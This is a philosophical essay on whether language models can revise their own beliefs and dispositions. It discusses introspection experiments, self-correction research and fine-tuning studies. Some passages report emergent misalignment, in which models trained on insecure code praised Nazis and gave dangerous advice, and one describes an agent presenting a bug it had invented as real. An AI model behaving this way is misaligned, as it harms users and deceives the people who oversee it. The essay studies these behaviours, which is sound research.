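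In his main example, an attacker shows an arrow pointing left or right and then moves that way, and the defender must move the same way to block it. At first the defender moves at random, because the arrows mean nothing to it. Each arrow has a link to each move, and the chance of a move is the weight of its link divided by the total for that arrow. If all the weights start at 1 and every success adds 1 to the link used, then one success with an arrow raises the chance of the correct move from 1/2 to 2/3, and nine successes raise it to 10/11.

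Räz compares this defender with two others. One is hard-wired to make the correct move every time, so its designers settled everything it does. The other always moves at random. The learner's probabilities are neither the designers' choice nor a matter of chance, so Räz concludes that they are up to the model and calls them its own simple reasons for its moves. He admits that this agency is very rudimentary and that the designers still chose the learning rule and the layout of the links. He expects more flexible versions to take over some of these choices.

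Räz's comparison leaves out the attacker, whose habits determine the learned probabilities. Ten learners that face the same attacker will learn much the same probabilities, and if the attacker always moves the opposite way to its arrow, they will learn the opposite responses. It is at least as natural to say that the probabilities are up to the attacker. He is more convincing when he says that learning is necessary for control than when he treats the result of learning as under the model's control.

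In his next example, the arrows suddenly reverse their meaning after 250 rounds. Defenders that gradually forget what they have learned recover faster than those that forget little, but they block fewer attacks before the change. When a person revises a belief, one of the main things she has to judge is how readily to give up an old lesson that new evidence contradicts, whereas in this model a designer decides that in advance by setting a number.

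### The trainer's part in the learning

Critics of Dretske's reply can point out that trainers choose what to reinforce, but that choice isn't enough to show that a network's representations belong to the trainer. Trainers decided that AlexNet should call pandas "panda" and that DQN should try for a high score. In the same way, the experimenter decided that the rat would get food only for pressing the lever in the light, and it doesn't follow that the rat's perception of the light is the experimenter's.

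The two cases still differ. The experimenter could use food as a reward only because rats already want it. As Ludwig explains, Dretske identified the simplest kind of desire with a tendency to form a link between an inner state and a movement when the movement brings a certain result. The rat's brain has this tendency for food and will keep it after the experiment. For AlexNet, the tendency to form whatever links reduce the loss was in a separate training program that people wrote and later switched off. If we count that program as part of the system, the system had something like a desire during training. If we don't, the network may have representations, but it never had a desire that they helped satisfy.

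Ludwig also argues that a state acquires its function too late to explain why it causes a certain behaviour. It acquires the function only when it comes to cause that behaviour because of what it indicates, so the explanation is that the state used to indicate something. A defender of Dretske can say that when we mention what a state represents, we are pointing to that earlier fact. Ludwig replies that we could then simply mention the earlier fact.

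This limits how far Dretske's account can support the claim that a network revises itself, whatever it means for his account of behaviour. Before the training step, the colour signal in the pellet network indicated red pellets but represented nothing, since it had no influence on the output. The step gave the signal that influence and therefore a meaning, so the meaning can't have guided the correction that produced it.

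Dretske's reply therefore makes a good case that a network's states can have content, at least of a coarse kind, and so that a network can be wrong about something. It doesn't show that a network can detect its own errors. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas pattern, the model answered "Sacramento" even though the prompt still mentioned Dallas. The reply also doesn't show that a network evaluates possible changes to itself, because even R-Max's search compares only actions. As for authorship, a network's learned states can belong to it in Dretske's sense even if it had no part in the learning. The trainer decided that red pellets were food, the gradient determined which weight to raise, and the colour signal began to mean something only once the change was complete.

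## The reply from self-modelling

R-Max changes its route when its table shows that a door is worth nothing, but it doesn't check whether the table is right. A defender of networks can reply that this is only a limit of R-Max. If another system represented its own beliefs and dispositions, judged one of them bad, and changed because of that judgement, it would do more than undergo a change. It would come close to meeting all four conditions for self-revision. This idea comes from philosophers who asked what makes a person's actions her own.

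### What reflection would require

Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* compares two drug addicts. One craves the drug but wants not to act on the craving. Frankfurt called this second desire a second-order desire because it is about the first. If the craving makes the man take the drug anyway, he can truthfully say that it moved him against his will. The other addict has the same craving but doesn't care whether he acts on it. Frankfurt called him a wanton, and thought that he lacked something essential to being a person.

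To meet Frankfurt's standard, a network would need a state that represents one of its dispositions, a preference about whether that disposition should control its output, and some way for the preference to affect whether it does. Suppose a chatbot tends to flatter people and, when asked, writes that it would rather not. That sentence is evidence of a second-order preference only if it depends on something inside the network other than a habit of writing such sentences. If the preference can't make the chatbot flatter people less, the chatbot is at best like the unwilling addict.

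In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Christine Korsgaard held that people can step back from an impulse and ask whether it gives them a reason to act. Likewise, someone who seems to see a bridge can ask whether to believe her eyes. For actions, Korsgaard thought we answer by checking whether we can endorse the impulse given how we see ourselves, for instance as a parent or a citizen. To revise itself in this sense, a network would need a model of itself, a standard for judging its own dispositions, and the ability to reject any that failed.

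An old objection to Frankfurt is that a second-order desire is just another desire, so it isn't obvious why it should represent what the person really wants. The objection is harder to answer for a network, because a trainer could install the preference against flattery in the same way as the flattery.

Revision may also not need this kind of reflection. The walker looked at the river, the map and the church tower, and she could have given up her belief in the bridge without thinking about her beliefs. Some philosophers hold that we usually find out whether we believe something this way, by considering whether it is true. A self-model matters more for faults such as habitual overconfidence, which don't show up when we look at the world and which a person can correct only by thinking about herself.

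### Three abilities that are easy to confuse

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model until it recommends risky investments, and the model then accurately describes itself as a risk-taker. The model may be repeating a press release that described it that way, in which case it would have given the same answer even if the fine-tuning had failed. Giving the answer because of the disposition is a further ability, which we can test by checking whether the answer changes when the disposition does. Correcting the disposition is a separate ability. An addict may describe his craving accurately because he feels it, yet be unable to do anything about it.

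Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets out four criteria that help with the first two abilities. A model's report about an internal state must be accurate, and it must depend causally on that state. The dependence must also be internal, which rules out a model that concludes something is wrong with it from reading odd sentences in its earlier answers, as anyone else could. Finally, the model must represent the state as its own and base the report on that representation. If researchers stimulate a network to favour the word "love", it may complete "I am thinking about" with "love" without having represented any fact about itself.

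Comsa and Shanahan defend a less demanding definition of introspection in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), while Song and colleagues argue for a stricter one, which requires a model's reports to be more reliable than anything an outsider could work out with no more computation. Meeting the less demanding definition is enough to make a report useful to engineers. The dispute matters less for self-revision than it seems, since a judgement about oneself can lead to a good correction even if an outsider could have made the same judgement. For example, a doctor can treat her own infection using the same test results that any colleague would use.

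### Predicting one's own answers

In an early test of whether models know things about themselves, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked models how they would respond to a prompt, without letting them write out any reasoning first. For example, a model might be asked for the second letter of the word it would use to continue "Near the summits of Mount". If it would continue with "Fuji", the right answer is "u".

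Before fine-tuning, models predicted their own behaviour about as badly as a program that always guesses the most common answer. After fine-tuning on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, GPT-4o's accuracy on new kinds of task rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. It might simply have learned general patterns from the examples, so the researchers also trained GPT-4o on the behaviour of Llama 70B, a smaller model made by Meta. GPT-4o then predicted Llama's behaviour with 31.8% accuracy, while Llama predicted its own with 48.5%. GPT-4o also predicted its own behaviour better than Llama did, and training on more examples didn't remove the advantage of self-prediction.

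The researchers then changed the self-predicting GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from a different model, without giving it new examples of predictions about itself. Afterwards, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. This is fairly good evidence that the predictions depended on the dispositions they described.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the model may simulate itself, by working out what it would say and then reading off the second letter. That would explain why models failed to predict the length of their responses or the sentiment of a film review they would write, since a single pass through the network can't simulate a long text. It would also mean that the model could predict its answers without examining its dispositions. Similarly, a man asked what he would order at a restaurant can look at the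 menu and choose. He will predict his order better than a stranger would, without having thought about or criticised his tastes.

Models also had no advantage in predicting themselves where self-knowledge would have been most useful for self-correction. The researchers trained Llama to predict when a hint or a question like "Are you sure?" would sway its answer. Llama was right 74.5% of the time, but GPT-4o, trained on the same facts about Llama, was right 76.5% of the time. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) cautions that two models can differ in their training data and in what they learn easily, which alone could make one of them better at predicting itself. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reported that leading models do have privileged access to their own tendencies, though a model that did well on one of its tasks didn't necessarily do well on others.

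### Describing what fine-tuning has done

In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to have a particular disposition and then asked them about it. Models that had learned to make risky decisions described themselves as risk-seeking, and models that had learned to write insecure code could produce statements such as "The code I write is insecure".

In a separate experiment, Plunkett and colleagues (2025) controlled more tightly what the models learned. According to *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026), the researchers assigned random weightings to the features that bear on a choice and trained models to choose accordingly. The models could then report the weightings quite accurately, even though random numbers can't be guessed from general knowledge.

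Such results show that a model can describe itself accurately without having read the description. It is less clear whether the disposition causes the description. Fine-tuning might have separately made the model take risks and associate itself with risk. Plunkett's group also acknowledged that the reports might draw on stored knowledge about the model, not on monitoring of its choices as it makes them. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), Bozoukov and colleagues found that a single direction in such a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, can capture the effect. To find out whether the description depends on the disposition, researchers would need to change only the disposition and ask the model to describe itself again.

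As far as these accounts show, none of these models objected to the disposition it described. A model that outputs "The code I write is insecure" and then writes more insecure code is like Frankfurt's wanton, who acts on his desires without caring which of them move him to act.

### Planting a concept

Lindsey changed a model's internal state directly to see whether its report would change too. To get a representation of bread, he recorded a Claude model's activations just before it responded to a request such as "Tell me about bread", and subtracted the average activations for other words. He then told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its network and asked whether it detected one, while adding the representation to its activations.

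A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before writing the injected word and named the right concept. With the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials, and in 100 trials without an injection it never claimed to detect one. Injections didn't make it more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions whose answer was no. In one failed trial, the model denied detecting anything, then wrote "amphitheaters" where it didn't belong, commented that this was odd, and changed its answer to yes. It could have learned about that injection by reading its own text.

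In another experiment that bears directly on authorship, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" as the model's reply to an unrelated question. When asked about it afterwards, the model usually called the word an accident. If he had also injected the representation of bread into the activations before that reply, the model tended to accept the word as intended. Its answer therefore depended on an earlier internal state. But Lindsey had planted that state as well as the word, so the model accepted as its own something he had produced. This is like the hypnotist removing the walker's belief in the bridge and also convincing her that she had thought the matter through.

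### Detecting that something is unusual

Later work suggests that models detect less than the examples imply. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in up to 54% of coherent responses, but it named the right concept in at most 14%. About three-quarters of its 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple".

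If the models detected an injection by reading the injected concept, their wrong guesses should at least have been related to it. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is odd and then guess what it is. They compare this with a classic psychological account in which people can sense that something has happened in their minds and then make up an explanation. Their controls also give reason for caution, since at one setting an injection led Qwen to report in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands. At the layers they trusted most, false claims like this were still less common than reports of an injection.

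Singh and colleagues asked whether the models were detecting any internal change. They added trials that left the activations alone and instead told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported these as injected thoughts too. When the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a separate answer, Llama did little better than chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

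They also argue that even a perfect score wouldn't establish self-monitoring. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever its activations exceeded a certain size. Its report would be accurate and would depend on its internal state, but the program wouldn't represent anything about itself. Distinguishing this program from one with a self-model requires evidence about the mechanism.

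Some of that evidence exists. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced the detection of injected concepts in Gemma 3, an open model from Google, to a two-stage circuit. One group of features pushes the model towards answering no by default. Other features, which vary with the concept, respond to injections and suppress that group. The researchers showed that a general tendency to say yes can't account for all of this. But a circuit that removes a default "no" when something unusual happens could still be an elaborate alarm.

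Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, tested how much a successful report requires. They disturbed the activations of OLMo 3 32B on one of nine numbered sentences as it read them, then asked it which one. They also trained a simple classifier to find the disturbed sentence from the model's activations. Early in the model's training, the classifier was right 98.3% of the time, while the model answered at chance, 11.1%. By the end of pretraining, the model was right 89.6% of the time. Even in a network with random weights, the classifier was right 37.2% of the time. A disturbance leaves a trace that is easy to find, so a model may learn to report it without any broader access to its own workings. These results don't show that the model uses the same trace as the classifier.

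Self-revision faces a further problem that better controls wouldn't solve. The detection condition requires a system to register that one of its states is wrong. A planted representation of bread isn't a mistake, and a model that reports it has registered only that one of its states is unusual. Similarly, a person who feels dizzy knows that something is the matter with her, but she hasn't discovered a false belief.

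### What a model can put into words

Being able to put its own states into words helps a model criticise them. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a way to find states that a model can verbalise. For each word in the vocabulary, they calculated how a small change in the activations at a given layer would affect the model's chance of producing that word, immediately or later, averaged over a thousand texts. This gives a direction in the activations for each word.

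The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, the direction for "soccer" was strongly active. When they replaced it with the direction for "rugby", the model answered "Rugby". They then split the model's whole representation of a concept into the part that lies along such directions and the rest. The first part accounted for only 6 or 7% of the variation, but swapping it put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest.

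So the model could report only a small part of what it represented, but it still used the rest. When asked for the next word of a passage that called for an adjective, Sonnet supplied one, though "adjective" appeared among its reportable states only when it was asked which part of speech should come next.

This gives more support to the claim that some reports depend on the states they describe. It also suggests a limit on reflection, because a network may have many dispositions that affect its output but that it can't describe. Similarly, people can't describe much of their own grammar or many of their habits.

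### Correcting an answer

A system that can describe its states may still be unable to correct them. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang and colleagues had models answer reasoning questions, look for problems in their answers, and answer again. Without outside help, the second answers were often worse than the first. Some earlier studies reported gains, but they used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, so the model did not have to detect for itself whether an answer was wrong.

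A model can become less accurate by reviewing its answers. Suppose it gets 80 questions out of 100 right and, on review, abandons a tenth of its correct answers. It loses 8, so it has to correct 8 of its 20 wrong answers, or 40%, to get back to 80. A model that abandons right and wrong answers at the same rate will lose more than it gains, so review helps only if the model can tell which answers are wrong.

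Developers have since trained models for this ability. In 2024, Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind used reinforcement learning over two attempts at the same problem, with an extra reward for correcting a wrong first answer on the second attempt. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model whose training rewarded correct final answers and a required format. Nobody gave it examples of checking, but during training its solutions grew longer and it re-examined its steps more often. The 2023 finding therefore no longer holds for language models in general.

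These corrections can meet much of the standard that the walker set. A model might write that 17 × 23 is 381, then multiply 17 by 20 and by 3, add the results and replace 381 with 391. The second calculation supports the new answer and also helps to produce it. Researchers can test whether a model has only learned to write text that looks like checking by altering the check. If the final answer changes as a result, the check helps determine the answer.

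Gurnee and colleagues found that a model can detect a conflict without acting on it. They first had Sonnet 4.5 choose between pairs of outcomes with no accepted right answer, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. Then they wrote the start of its reply, choosing the option it had rejected. Immediately afterwards, the word "BUT" was strongly active among its reportable states, much more so than in the same model before its training as an assistant. Yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the option it had rejected. When the opening they wrote instead contained a factual error, such as the wrong capital city, or a choice that plainly didn't suit the person described, the model corrected itself or stopped in nearly every case.

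The difference is interesting in light of Frankfurt's addicts. The model's assessment usually changed what it wrote about facts, but something like an objection to its own preferences had no effect. An active "BUT" is only slight evidence for a second-order desire, since the word could mark a clash between two options without representing either as the model's own preference.

Another of their results looks more like a judgement about the model's own state. When they told Sonnet not to think about a concept while copying a sentence, the concept nearly always became active anyway. Words beginning with "fail" also became active in 93% of trials, compared with 17% in the model before its assistant training. These words never appeared when the instruction was to think about the concept. The researchers only tentatively interpret this as a sign of self-monitoring, because the instruction itself,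 rather than the failure to follow it, might have activated the words.

### Asking a model about its training

Some developers ask their models about training. In *Commitments on Model Deprecation and Preservation* (2025), Anthropic said that it would interview models before retiring them, ask about their development and use, and record any preferences about future models. In a trial run, Claude Sonnet 3.6's responses were broadly neutral about its retirement and included a request to standardise the interviews. Anthropic did not promise to act on such preferences.

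A model's approval of how it was trained looks like Korsgaard's reflective endorsement, but training shapes that approval too. Macar and colleagues give a measure of how strong this influence can be. Chatbots learn in training to refuse certain requests, and the researchers suspected that the same training teaches them to deny having thoughts. They removed the direction in Gemma's activations that produces refusals and asked it again about injected concepts. At one injection strength, the detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. The unmodified model had answered no in many cases when something inside it could have supported a yes.

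Training can also produce the approval directly. Suppose a company rewards a model for cautious answers and, separately, for saying that it values caution. If an interviewer asks whether it is glad to be cautious, it will say yes. But if the company had rewarded recklessness and praise of recklessness, the model would have said the opposite just as firmly. Upbringing shapes people's values too, so an endorsement can't be disqualified merely because training produced it. The model's approval would be more credible if there were evidence that it could have disapproved for good reasons, for example if it criticised a trained habit once someone showed it that the habit did harm.

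Interviews can still show what a model is disposed to say about itself, and an interviewer can vary the wording to see whether the answers stay consistent. They can also produce claims that researchers can check, such as a model's claim that it tends to agree with users too readily. The model's behaviour is better evidence about such a claim than a second interview.

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, objects that even a reliable self-report cannot count as an endorsement. On this view, someone who makes a commitment can be challenged, asked to justify it and made to bear the consequences, and only participants in a human practice can be held accountable in this way. Fenoglio accepts that the experiments on introspection show causal connections between states and reports, but holds that no amount of evidence about behaviour could make a system accountable in this sense.

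This does distinguish a promise from a printout, but it is less convincing about revision. The walker was alone at the river, and nobody was going to hold her to her belief about the bridge. Fenoglio could reply that she had learned to give and assess reasons among other people. But a network is also trained on many human arguments. Anyone who says this isn't enough, because nobody can hold the network to account, is now asking whether it can be blamed for a belief rather than whether it can revise one.

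### The weights after a correction

Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Australia, and it gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.6 and "Canberra" 0.4. It answers "Sydney", goes over some facts about the Australian parliament, and corrects itself. It answers "Canberra" for the rest of the conversation. But the weights haven't changed, so when another user asks the same question in a new conversation, the probabilities are again 0.6 and 0.4.

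In the first conversation, the model's assessment may well have caused the change. If so, the authorship condition holds for the answer, but not for the disposition to say "Sydney", which is still there. By Frankfurt's standard that might be enough, since the unwilling addict can act freely without losing his craving, provided that the desire he wants to act on is the one that moves him. If the company saves the correction and adds it to later conversations, the model can keep giving the right answer for years with the same weights, like a man with a poor memory who relies on a notebook. But the walker had stopped believing in the bridge, so she didn't have to overcome that belief every time she planned a route.

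Someone has to train the model again to change the disposition itself, and the model's own words can be the training data. Gurnee and colleagues did this with Claude Haiku 4.5. They interrupted it partway through thousands of tasks and asked it to write a reflection, for example on the most honest thing it could do next. They gave it principles from Anthropic's document on how its models should behave and told it to apply them to the task in its reflection. Then they fine-tuned the model to produce the same reflections without being given the principles.

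Afterwards the model behaved better even when nobody asked it to reflect. In one test, it had to report on the work of an agent that had failed to find a software bug and had created one itself. On a scale where 1 means presenting the invented bug as real, the model's average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When the researchers suppressed the directions for words about ethics and reflection that training had made more active, the score rose again to 0.22. Learning what to say about such situations had changed how the model acted in them.

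This experiment comes closest, of those described here, to a model changing its weights through its own reflection. Haiku's assessments of particular tasks went into the update, and different reflections would have produced different weights. But the researchers chose the principles and told Haiku to apply them. It never assessed whether to adopt them or whether to be trained. If Haiku had written that one of the principles was mistaken, the update rule would have made it more likely to write that again, unless the researchers had discarded the reflection.

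## Does a gradient update weigh reasons, or only apply causes?

When researchers fine-tuned Haiku on its own reflections, gradient descent made the words in them more probable, as it would have done with a text that contained no reasons. Similarly, a student can memorize a proof without finding it convincing. To say whether an update can do more than this, we need some idea of what learning from evidence requires.

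### Evidence, pills and blows to the head

Jerry Fodor, an American philosopher of mind, argued in his 2008 book *LOT 2* that if people learn the concept of a cow from experience, the experience must give them evidence about what the concept applies to (quoted in Margolis and Laurence 2011, *Learning Matters*). This influential view makes learning "some sort of rational process". The evidential connection is missing if a surgeon implants the concept, or if someone acquires it by swallowing a pill or hitting her head.

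Fodor thought that only testing hypotheses against evidence could count as learning. To test the hypothesis that a concept applies to cows, a child must already be able to think about cows, so she already has the concept. Fodor concluded that nobody learns concepts and that people acquire all of them through brute biological processes. On this view, a network can't learn concepts by gradient descent any more than a child can learn them from parents or schools.

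Margolis and Laurence reject the charge of circularity. They describe a dancer who watches a complicated Scottish dance and corrects her idea of it after each viewing. When she realises that only one step is missing, she has all the evidence she needs for the complete sequence but has not yet put it together. *Don't trust Fodor's guide in Monte Carlo* (2023) answers the charge differently, arguing that a learner who generates hypotheses at random can find the right one by luck, without having been able to form it beforehand.

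Their other objection bears more directly on networks. They describe a mental system that tracks how often two properties occur together. If many things have both and few have only one, it forms a new concept that combines them. The system tests no hypothesis, but the concepts it forms depend reliably on its surroundings, and its function is to produce such concepts. Margolis and Laurence think this may be all the rationality that concept learning needs, even if the learner doesn't recognise the evidence as evidence. Antony (2020), in *Not rational, but not brutely causal either*, also argues for a third category, processes she calls "intelligible-causal".

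Gradient descent seems to belong in this middle category. In the pellet network, which weight rose depended on which property predicted food. The effects of a blow to the head don't depend on facts about pellets in this way. But the walker at the river compared two explanations of what she saw and ruled one out, whereas a gradient step computes a single direction from the current weights and examples, without comparing alternatives.

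### One weight, two sources

Suppose a network multiplies its input by one weight and is trained on two examples, both with an input of 1, whose targets are 3 and 0. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient is (weight − 3) for the first example and (weight − 0) for the second. These add up to zero when the weight is 1.5, so training settles there, though the value matches neither target.

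Suppose a model is trained to predict the depth of a river at one spot from two records, 3 metres and 0 metres. A surveyor measured the 3 with a pole, but a computer filled in the 0 because somebody left the box on a form blank. Anyone who knew this would ignore the second record. Gradient descent on squared error still settles at 1.5, because the update rule balances the two errors without representing where each record came from or testing which one deserves belief.

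A learner that trusted the first source four times as much would multiply that source's error by 4. It would settle where 4 × (weight − 3) + weight = 0, at a weight of 2.4. Engineers can put such a factor into the loss, and a factor of zero for the blank form would give a weight of 3. In each case, though, an engineer has assessed the sources and the network has learned from that assessment.

### Gradient descent as Bayesian inference

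The factor of 4 has a standard interpretation in statistics. In Bayesian inference, a learner starts with a probability for each hypothesis and adjusts it according to how well the hypothesis predicted the evidence. Suppose the learner has no earlier opinion about the depth, and the errors of both sources follow a bell curve. Bayes's rule then weights each report by one over the square of its source's typical error. If the second source's errors are typically twice as large as the first's, the most probable depth is 2.4. If both sources are equally accurate, it is 1.5.

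Engineers often add a penalty for large weights, which also has a Bayesian interpretation. If the penalty here is half the square of the weight, the weight settles at 1. A Bayesian would reach the same answer if she had initially expected a depth near zero and trusted that expectation as much as either report.

A Bayesian ends up with a probability distribution over possible depths, called the posterior, which describes how sure to be of each one. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows that ordinary training can approximate this distribution. In stochastic gradient descent, each step uses a random sample of the data. If the learning rate stays constant, the weight never settles, because one example pulls it towards 3 and another towards 0. Over a long run, the values it passes through form a distribution that, with the right settings, is close to the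 posterior.

In the river example, suppose each step uses one of the two records at random and each source has a typical error of 1 metre. The posterior then has an average of 1.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.71. With a learning rate of 0.36, the weight fluctuates with the same average and spread. At 0.1, its spread is only 0.34, as if there were about four times as much evidence. At 1, each step moves the weight all the way to the latest target.

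So the amount of confidence depends on a number that engineers usually choose for other reasons, such as speed. An earlier paper, *A Variational Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms* (2016), makes its claim specifically for very large amounts of data. Other algorithms include safeguards so that they sample from the exact posterior in the long run, but they explore it more slowly. *No Intelligence Without Statistics* (2025), an overview of the field, mentions the need for "the right amount of noise", but then calls the boundary between optimisation and inference "often nonexistent".

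Even a perfect match with a Bayesian's estimates would not show that a network weighs evidence. For example, a ring could slide along a ruler between two equal springs, one pulling it towards 3 and the other towards 0, each with a force proportional to the ring's distance from that mark. The ring would stop at 1.5, or at 2.4 if the first spring were four times as stiff. The energy in the springs follows the same formula as the loss, so the ring always stops at the estimate a Bayesian with the matching assumptions would reach, even though it hasn't considered any reports.

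The Bayesian reading shows that training can produce the belief a rational learner would have, given certain assumptions. In the simple case, those assumptions are built into the loss, and training never changes them. A better Bayesian would estimate each source's accuracy from its record. A one-weight network cannot do this, but a large network may learn to do something like it.

### Learning which source to believe

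*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) tested this with Pythia, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. The experiment used six questions about each of 4,000 famous people and replaced their names with meaningless aliases, so Cleopatra might become "xyz". The training text included definitions that linked an alias to a person. Each definition began with one of two tags, random six-character strings that meant nothing to the model beforehand.

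In the first stage of fine-tuning, the model learned from definitions and from questions with answers. If a definition had the first tag, the answers always fitted the person it named, for example by saying that "xyz" was a queen. If it had the second tag, they never did. The first tag therefore marked a reliable source and the second an unreliable one, but the model could learn this only by connecting separate pieces of text.

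The second stage contained only definitions of new aliases. This time, when the researchers tested the model, they scored its answers as if definitions with either tag were true. The model did better on questions about aliases whose definitions had the reliable tag. The researchers call the differences "small but significant". They ran the experiment 20 times with new tags, aliases and groupings, so the result didn't depend on a particular string of letters.

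The training loss was also almost the same for both sets of sentences, so the model hadn't learned one set better. The sets differed in how much their definitions affected the model's other answers. When the tags in the first stage were unrelated to reliability, the model no longer favoured either tag. When the tags were right 95% of the time, it relied more on the tag than on whether a particular definition fitted the answers. People do something similar when they believe a mistake in a newspaper that is usually right.

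The same update rule can change a weight by different amounts for the same error, depending on which source the error comes from. In the first section's chain of two weights, the gradient for the first weight was −4 when the second weight was 1. With the same error and a second weight of 0.25, it would have been −1. So if earlier training has set one source's connection to 1 and another's to 0.25, an error from the first source will change the shared weight four times as much as the same error from the second.

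What happens in Pythia is less clear. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that the gradients for new definitions with the reliable tag were closer in direction to the gradients for the related answers, so learning such a definition also tended to improve the answers. They measured this before the model had trained on any of those definitions, so its first stage of training had already determined what the later updates would teach it.

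The model didn't seem to be checking the source when it answered. A simple classifier couldn't identify the definition's tag from the model's activations during a question. The researchers had no full explanation, and they were puzzled that the model did best with a third, unseen tag when asked directly for the name behind an alias. At least on that test, the model may have learned to discount the unreliable source more than to trust the reliable one.

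The effect was larger in bigger models, and a weak version also appeared in a small model with no previous training. All of the data were artificial, so it isn't known how much this happens when companies train models on ordinary text.

### The same code for a different purpose

The next experiment kept the model's training answers the same and changed only the reason for them. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes how Betley's group discovered what it called emergent misalignment in 2025. The group fine-tuned models to respond to programming requests with insecure code, without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

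Betley's group also trained models on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code, and the other paired the same insecure code with requests that stated a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither kind of model became broadly misaligned. The group suggested that the request for teaching material explained the insecure code without any bad intention, so training did not push the model towards being malicious in general.

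This is the clearest evidence so far that an update can depend on something like a reason. The models learned very different things from being trained to produce the same words. But the control was less clean than it first appeared. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the same teaching data and again found almost no misalignment with ordinary questions. When they phrased the questions like requests for class materials, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. In one example, the model wrote that women belong in the kitchen. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with either phrasing. For GPT-4o trained on the teaching data, the rate was only 0.3%.

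So the teaching request partly confined the bad behaviour to similar settings but did not prevent it. A student who writes insecure code for a security class has no reason to become sexist when someone mentions a class.

Other 2026 studies differ on how general the effect is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o, where training on insecure code raised misalignment by 13.4 percentage points on the researchers' own test and by 23.1 points on a test of deception. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an attempt by Schreiber and Goldstein that found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open-weight models. It also cites a study by Dickson in which models trained on the teaching data were more misaligned than models with no fine-tuning, and concludes that this control is "a graded quantity, not a floor".

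*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes that the fine-tuning erodes internal structures built by earlier safety training. If so, the update is more like an injury than a conclusion the model drew from the insecure code. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found that models that started out better aligned got worse by a larger amount, as we would expect if they had more of those structures to lose. But damage alone doesn't explain why the same code does less harm when someone has asked for it. The explanation also has to include how the model processes the request.

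There is also more direct evidence that what a model has already learned affects the result. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' activations on the test questions before the harmful fine-tuning. They could predict from these activations how well aligned the answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

### Telling a model what to expect

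Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) turned this dependence on context into a method in *Inoculation Prompting*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on solutions to maths problems, with every solution written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinarily, a model trained on these picks up both habits. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to the training examples and removed it for the test, the model answered in English but still often used capitals.

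They repeated the experiment with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. When instructed at test time to be helpful and concise, the model trained with the Spanish instruction answered in capitalised English 75% of the time, compared with 2% for the model trained without it. The fine-tuning data for both models contained no capitalised English.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training has less to change. The usual logarithmic loss supports this, because the push on the score of the wanted word is 1 minus the probability the model already gives it. The push is 0.99 for a Spanish word with a probability of 0.01, but only 0.05 if the instruction has already raised that probability to 0.95. The capitals are still unexpected, so training continues to change the model's use of them.

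The method also worked on emergent misalignment. With the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in the training data, models learned to write insecure code but became much less misaligned elsewhere. An instruction that described the subtle errors in the code also worked. A placebo with very similar wording, which said only that users often ask for code, did not work, so the content of the instruction mattered and not just its presence.

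In the most telling version, the researchers first taught Qwen to answer in Spanish when the instructions called it Bob. They then trained it on Spanish written in capitals, with the instruction "You are Bob". This was about as effective as the explicit instruction at preventing a general habit of speaking Spanish. The name has no obvious connection with Spanish, so the effect must have come from what the model had learned about Bob. A similar test, in which the model had learned that Alice uses capitals, worked less well.

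Other results make it harder to describe this as responding to reasons. Tan and colleagues trained models to express odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, which also caused some emergent misalignment. The "malicious, evil" instruction reduced the misalignment, even though malice doesn't explain such tastes. Bad taste in music is also no evidence of malice, so if the model treated one as a sign of the other, it was following an association that a sensible person would reject.

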